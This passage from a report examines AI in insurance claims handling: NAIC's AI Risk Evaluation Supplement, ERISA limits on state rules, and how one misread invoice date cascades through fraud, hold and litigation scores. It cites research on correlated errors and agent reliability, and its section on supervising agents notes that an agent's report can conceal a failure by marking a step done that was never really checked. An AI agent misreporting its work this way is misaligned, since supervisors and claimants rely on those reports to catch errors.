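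The NAIC is also testing a questionnaire that examiners can use to see whether these programmes work. Twelve states, including California and Florida, began the pilot in March 2026 and planned to finish in September. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that ten insurers were due to take part. Some states used the questions in planned examinations, and others sent them out separately.

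During the pilot the NAIC renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The August draft, published by NAIC (2026), lists almost every stage of a claim among its examples of AI use, from assigning and triaging claims to image analysis, reserves, fraud detection and litigation. It asks insurers, among other things:

- how they assess a system's autonomy and reversibility;
- whether a person is in the loop when a system directly affects consumers, whether it handles many transactions, and how staff find and correct errors;
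- whether introducing the system led to staff cuts;
- whether the people who test a system are independent of those who built it.

Reversibility was a suggested extra question in the version that states used to plan the pilot, but the August draft makes it a standard question. The question about staff cuts is also useful, because an insurer that halves its claims team may still involve a person in every denial, but with half as much staff time for each.

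Examiners will learn little by asking only whether a person is in the loop. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told regulators in August that when he asked insurers about governance, their most consistent answer was that a person was in the loop. They mostly told him this in conversation and seldom provided documents. He suggested asking for an example in which a person had challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. Almost any insurer could find one example, so examiners should also ask for the results of tests with planted errors.

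Insurers' associations tried to narrow the questionnaire. According to minutes published by NAIC (2026), the American Council of Life Insurers proposed leaving out algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions. Regulators refused because such systems still influence the people who decide. That was the right choice for claims, where a fraud score or suggested settlement can do harm even when a handler is involved throughout. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association wanted the questionnaire to focus on potentially high-risk systems and worried about confidentiality. Regulators partly addressed the confidentiality concern by tying the questionnaire more closely to examinations, which usually have legal confidentiality protections.

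The August draft's definition of risk has a weakness. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the changes, says regulators want to know a system's inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls. This stops an insurer from calling a denial model low-risk just because a person signs the denial letters. But the draft now defines inherent risk as the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting. If a model wrongly withholds $400 from each of 2,000 claimants, they lose $800,000 in total, but the insurer loses nothing unless they object.

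Other parts of the draft include questions about harm to consumers, and insurers must count models with a direct consumer impact separately from those with a material financial impact. Still, each insurer sets its own criteria for calling a model high-risk. Adding claimants' losses to the definition would make it harder for insurers to leave out a model that harms only claimants.

The NAIC's timetable set two rounds of public comment in the autumn and a vote on a final version at its national meeting in November 2026. Even if adopted, it would be an optional set of questions. Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues note in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* that an earlier draft stated that it creates no new governance requirements, and that the pilot leaves states free to regulate in other ways. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public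 Workshop Planned* (2026) reported in November that California's insurance department had asked insurers how they use AI and was also seeking the public's views.

### Self-insured employers and federal preemption

When an employer buys health insurance, the insurer must follow state laws on AI denials, including rules on who may refuse care. Those laws generally don't apply when the employer self-insures and uses the insurer only as an administrator, so two people with cards from the same insurer can have different protections.

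The difference comes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a 1974 federal law. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, except those that regulate insurance. It also forbids states from treating a self-insured plan as an insurer, so that exception does not apply to self-insured plans. About two-thirds of US workers with employer health coverage are in such plans. States can regulate some activities of the companies that administer these plans, but rules that dictate how a plan decides on benefits are the most likely to fail in court.

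Federal rules require a plan to give specific reasons for a denial and refer to the terms on which it relied. The person who reviews an appeal must be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate, and must not defer to the first decision. If the denial involved medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a qualified health professional. None of these rules expressly requires a person to make the first decision, so a patient may have to appeal before anyone considers her case.

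Patients in employer plans, insured or self-insured, also have weaker remedies. A patient who wins in court under ERISA can usually recover the benefit and perhaps her legal costs, but not the extra damages available in a state bad-faith case. A wrongful denial therefore costs the plan less, so it has less financial reason to pay for careful review. Self-insured employers can correct this through their contracts, for example by requiring a clinician to decide every medical denial and by auditing a sample.

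A separate dispute is over whether the federal government should override state AI laws in general. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, and Congress has not passed a statute overriding them.

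A general federal AI law might leave state insurance rules in place, depending on its wording. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law does not override state insurance regulation unless that law specifically relates to insurance. For now, insurers should plan to follow each state's rules.

### The rules at each stage

The table lists only the main rules. European data protection rules can apply at any stage where software makes a significant decision about a person.

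| Stage | Binding in the EU and UK | Binding in the US | Guidance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake and triage | EU: tell people they are dealing with AI. UK: help policyholders to claim | State laws: reply promptly | EIOPA: consider vulnerable customers. NAIC: lists claim assignment and triage |
| Coverage check and damage estimate | UK: handle claims promptly and fairly | State laws: investigate reasonably. Some states: offer an inspection | EIOPA: oversight can offset weak explainability |
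| Reserve | Solvency rules: use complete, accurate and appropriate data | State solvency and financial reporting laws | EIOPA: actuaries control systems within their remit |
| Fraud flag | GDPR and UK equivalent: limits and safeguards if the score in effect decides | State claims laws. Fair Housing Act for home insurance | EIOPA: monitor for bias. NAIC: lists fraud detection |
| Denial or reduction | GDPR and UK equivalent: human intervention on request, stricter limits for health data. UK: no unreasonable rejection | State laws: give reasons. Some states: a clinician decides medical denials. ERISA: independent appeal | EIOPA: explain AI's influence on request. NAIC: counts denial and settlement models as direct consumer impact |
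| Approval and payment | Motor injury: reasoned offer or reply within three months. UK: pay within a reasonable time | State payment deadlines | NAIC: asks about reversibility and high-volume transactions |
| Litigation prediction | GDPR and UK equivalent: access to personal data, with exceptions, and safeguards if the score in effect sets the offer | State laws against forcing policyholders to sue through low offers | NAIC: lists litigation, but has no rule on using the score in offers |

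## What changes when the stages are linked or one AI agent runs them all?

Most rules and controls deal with a single stage of a claim, but the stages affect one another, so an error that does little harm at one stage can do much more at a later one. For example, the intake record supplies facts for the fraud score, that score can lead to a payment being held, and a long hold can raise the predicted likelihood of litigation.

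An output can also be put to a new use as it moves between stages, as when a fraud score meant to rank files for investigators is used to hold payments automatically. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. An insurer should know which of these each score is allowed to be used for.

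### One misread date in a water-damage claim

Suppose a kitchen pipe bursts on 6 March. A plumber comes the next day and writes a $640 invoice by hand, and the homeowner claims $9,000 for the repair and the ruined cabinets. The software that reads the invoice mistakes the 7 for a 1 and records the date as 1 March.

A repair bill dated before the leak looks like fraud, so the fraud score rises from 20 to 85 and software pauses the payment. A handler who sees only the score and the phrase "repair predates loss" refers the claim to the special investigation unit, where it waits 40 days. The homeowner, who has no working kitchen, phones six times. The litigation model uses days open, phone calls and fraud referrals, so its estimate of the chance that she will sue rises from 8% to 35%. The insurer moves her file to the team that handles lawsuits. That team raises the reserve and answers her in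 formal letters, and she hires a lawyer.

The litigation model may well have been right, since Savych and Neumark found that workers whose first payment came late were more likely to have lawyers. But here the insurer itself created the risk, and the 35% score doesn't show that.

A manager who opens the file on day 50 sees a fraud referral, a high litigation score and a larger reserve. All three come from one misread digit, but they look like separate warnings. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a similar effect among AI agents that work together, where an agent is more likely to adopt an error after several others have repeated it.

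Several people could have noticed the mistake, but each needed something that the previous step did not pass on.

| Step | What the next step receives | Who could notice | What they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | "Invoice date: 1 March" | The homeowner | The record beside a picture of the invoice |
| Fraud score | "85, repair predates loss" | The handler who refers the claim | A link from the reason to the invoice |
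| Hold | "Under investigation" | The employee who takes her calls | The question the investigator wants answered |
| Litigation score | "35%" | The litigation manager | The inputs behind the score and the cause of the delay |
| Dispute | The whole file, or a summary of it | The lawyers | The original invoice and a log of every step |

The homeowner could correct the date in seconds at intake, but by day 50 she has already lost 40 days. If nobody ever finds the error, the claim may also become a training example of a customer who submitted a suspicious invoice and then sued.

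### How a wrong figure becomes a plausible report

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested four AI agents that prepared financial reports in sequence. One extracted figures from company filings, one calculated changes, one wrote the text and one reviewed it. The researchers altered 346 figures just after the extraction. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as a separate checker without access to the filings, spotted 72% of the altered figures at that point but only 51% in the finished reports. By then, the agents had used a wrong cost to calculate a growth rate and had written a sentence about supply problems based on that rate. The reviewing agent had no source documents either, so it could only check whether the report was internally consistent.

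Singh and Pawar then used simple software to compare the numbers with the source material. With no check, 61% of the errors survived. One check at the end left 58%, and a check after every handoff left 16%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the final check, which could not send a report back for correction. But the earliest check alone caught 75% of the errors, almost as many as all the checks together (77%). This supports putting the most effort where facts first enter the file.

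In about a third of the cases where the checks caught an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one did not replace it. In a claim, an agent might delete the false invoice date but leave the fraud referral in place.

### Two checks that fail together

Suppose an insurer adds a second check, and each check alone misses 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1), or 10 in 1,000. But if the second check relies on the same AI summary or model as the first, it might repeat 80% of the first one's misses. Together they would then miss 8%, or 80 in 1,000, so the second check would catch only 20 of the 100 errors the first one missed.

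Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

In the example, ρ is 0 for the unrelated checks and about 0.78 for the overlapping ones.

A second model bought from another company may still miss many of the same errors as the first. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than within a family (0.36). Yet both models in a pair accepted the same false statement 8.9% of the time when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family, and a different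 way of reading the models reversed that small advantage. In Singh and Pawar's data, one model missed 45 of the 346 altered figures, and a model from another developer missed 30 of the same 45. The two models therefore missed the same figure in 8.7% of cases, compared with the 3.6% expected if their misses were unrelated.

Running the same model twice is worse still. When small models estimated quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the correlation between errors was 0.91 for two runs of the same model and 0.59 for two different models. Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same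 accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. More accurate models may share more errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among them.

People also share errors, but apparently fewer. Human annotators in Kohli's comparison were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.77 between three leading models and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between people. A human reviewer is therefore a good second check on a model, but only if they have access to different information. A reviewer who sees "Invoice date: 1 March" on a screen will accept it as readily as a second model would, unless they open the invoice or phone the plumber to check.

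An insurer can measure how often two checks miss the same errors by planting 200 errors and counting those that get past both. If each check misses 20 and their misses are unrelated, about 2 errors should get past both. If 16 do, the checks are mostly missing the same errors, and the insurer should change what the second check looks at before paying for a third.

### How reliable are agents over a whole claim?

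Datos Insights describes a mature claims agent that might handle everything from taking in the loss notice to starting the payment, with no human step. The closest published test is *InsClaimBench*, which gave six language models 3,780 synthetic motor, property and health claims. The models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of claims, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Claims experts decided 97% of a sample correctly, but they had the detailed rules, which the models did not have at that step.

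Small errors add up over a claim. The best model judged 95.5% of rules correctly, but a claim involved about 23 rules on average. It judged every rule correctly in 37% of claims, close to the 35% expected if errors were independent (0.955^23). In 48% to 67% of all claims, depending on the model, the decision on whether to pay was right even though the model had misjudged at least one rule. That might not matter if a person decided only whether to pay. In a linked system, though, a false finding that the homeowner neglected her pipes could stay in the file after the insurer has paid her and count against her next claim.

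In other office tasks, AI models have damaged documents over many steps. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models by having them make changes to real documents, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category, and then reverse them. After 20 edits, the leading models of spring 2026 had damaged about 25% of the content on average, mostly through a few severe errors that came without warning. Short trials were a poor guide to how models would do in longer ones. Two models each kept about 91% of the content after two edits, but after 20, one had kept 48% and the other 64%.

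An agent may also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten tries, but only about 36% on all ten. For claims, this could mean that two neighbours with identical losses receive different answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times on every task, and found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. The newest models broke fewer rules in simulated customer service, but the most common violation for all of them was a wrong charge or refund, which is worrying in software that might settle claims.

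Agents are improving quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects to an acceptable standard, up from a best score of 2.5% when the benchmark was released. Many claims are simpler than those projects, so 15.8% doesn't predict how many claims an agent could handle. An insurer should test the model it plans to use, because figures from even six months earlier may be too low.

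### Supervising an agent that takes many steps

The supervisor of a claims agent has far more to read than the reviewer of a single recommendation. The agent's plan, searches, messages and calculations may be longer than the claim file. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers coped by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. They also warn that an agent's report can conceal a failure. For example, a tick beside "Step 3: verify invoice" shows only that the agent reported the step as done.

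Asking for approval at every step makes this worse. If an agent asks 12 times per claim and a supervisor covers 60 claims in an eight-hour day, the supervisor has 40 seconds for each request. With three requests per claim, the supervisor has 2 minutes 40 seconds for each. The insurer should save approval requests for when the consequences for the claimant change, such as a longer hold, a refusal or an offer. Each request should show the two or three facts that would change the answer, with their sources. For the burst pipe, these are the date of the leak and the date on the invoice.

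Supervisors also need to see the steps the agent took to reach its result, because an unreliable process can still produce a correct one. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that an agent may reject, revise or adopt an error it receives, and that the final answer alone doesn't show which happened. Even if the fraud agent happened to ignore the false date this time, the insurer's intake tool still can't read the plumber's handwriting.

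### Designing the whole chain

An agent that runs every stage should have limited permissions at each one. While it reads documents, it should be able to record facts but not place a hold. While it scores fraud, it should not be able to change those facts. The payment system should keep its own checks. Permissions must also cover access to information, so the process that values a loss should never receive the litigation score.

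Every conclusion should include its source. The fraud reason in the example should read "invoice dated 1 March, read by software from a handwritten page, not confirmed", with a link to the page. The original documents should stay in a store that the agent can read but not edit, and the agent should add entries to the record instead of rewriting it, because Laban and colleagues found damage after repeated edits.

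Darapaneni and colleagues call such a record "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data to the final effect, with an entry for every handoff between agents. The draft *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* proposes a format for similar records, which would log who assigned the task, what evidence the agent used, and what a person changed and why. It would also distinguish an agent that declined to decide from one that ran out of time. This matters in claims because a file nobody has decided can look the same as one under investigation.

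Each score also needs a list of permitted uses, which the insurer enforces through access rights. The fraud score may rank files for investigators, but it should not enter the litigation model, the valuation or the choice of repair firm unless the insurer has tested it for that purpose. For the litigation model, the insurer should test whether fraud referrals still predict lawsuits after controlling for the delay they cause. If they don't, the score adds nothing to the prediction, and the insurer can reduce lawsuits by investigating faster.

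When someone corrects a fact, the system should find everything that depended on it. Changing the invoice date to 7 March should trigger a new fraud score, end the hold, recalculate the reserve and litigation score, and alert whoever is writing to the homeowner. The recalculated results can still be wrong. *InsClaimBench* includes pairs of claims that differ in a few facts. Even when models had judged the original claim correctly, they got wrong 29% to 40% of the intermediate conclusions that should have changed. A person should therefore confirm that the correction reached the payment and the letters.

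Testing each stage separately would miss many of these problems. If five stages are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, about one claim in ten contains an error somewhere (1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%). To see what happens to those errors, an insurer can plant misread dates and amounts at intake, run the claims through to the end, and count how many change the payment, the delay or the offer. It should also:

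- run the same claim several times, and with the claimant's account in different words, as Rabanser and colleagues did with their tasks;
- repeat the whole test after replacing any one model, since a new invoice reader can shift fraud scores even if the fraud model stays the same;
- run the chain on live claims without letting its outputs take effect, which CHAP calls shadow mode, before giving it any authority.

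Finally, one named person should answer for the outcome of each claim that leaves the automatic route. In the example, the intake team, the investigators and the litigation team could each show that they had followed procedure, but a claim owner would have had to ask why a customer with a burst pipe had waited 40 days. The owner needs the authority to correct the record, end a hold and order a payment, and few enough claims to have time to use it. For small claims that software pays without anyone opening the file, a manager should answer for their combined results.

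### Could one system make fewer mistakes than separate teams?

Supporters of a single agent can argue that the real problem is dividing the work. In many claims departments staffed by people, one employee takes the call, another values the damage and a third investigates, and each sees only part of the file. The homeowner may have told the call centre that the plumber was coming the next day, but the investigator never heard the call. A system that had read the whole file could have noticed that her account contradicted the invoice date and checked the invoice again. It also would not forget a document or lose one between departments.

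That is a good argument for bringing the information together, but a weaker one for letting one model make all the decisions, because the model could carry the same misreading from intake to the offer with no colleague to question it. It would also have information that should not affect the offer, such as how likely the homeowner is to sue. The models in *InsClaimBench* made many wrong payout decisions even with the complete file. The experts had the complete file too, so the test doesn't show how a team would have done if each person had seen only part of it.

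A fair trial would randomly assign similar claims to three groups: the existing separate teams, handlers who share one complete file and have a named owner for each claim, and an agent that has the same file and sends its refusals and reductions to a person. Without the second group, the insurer could credit the agent with an improvement that came from better access to documents. Independent experts would decide each claim again from the original documents, without knowing which group had handled it. They would count underpayments, overpayments and unjustified delays separately.

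The trial would need about 1,900 claims in each group to detect a fall in the share of wrongly decided claims from 6% to 4%. It should run through at least one storm and one model update. The insurer should also report the largest number of claims that any single fault affected, because an agent with a lower average error rate could still underpay every household on the same street.
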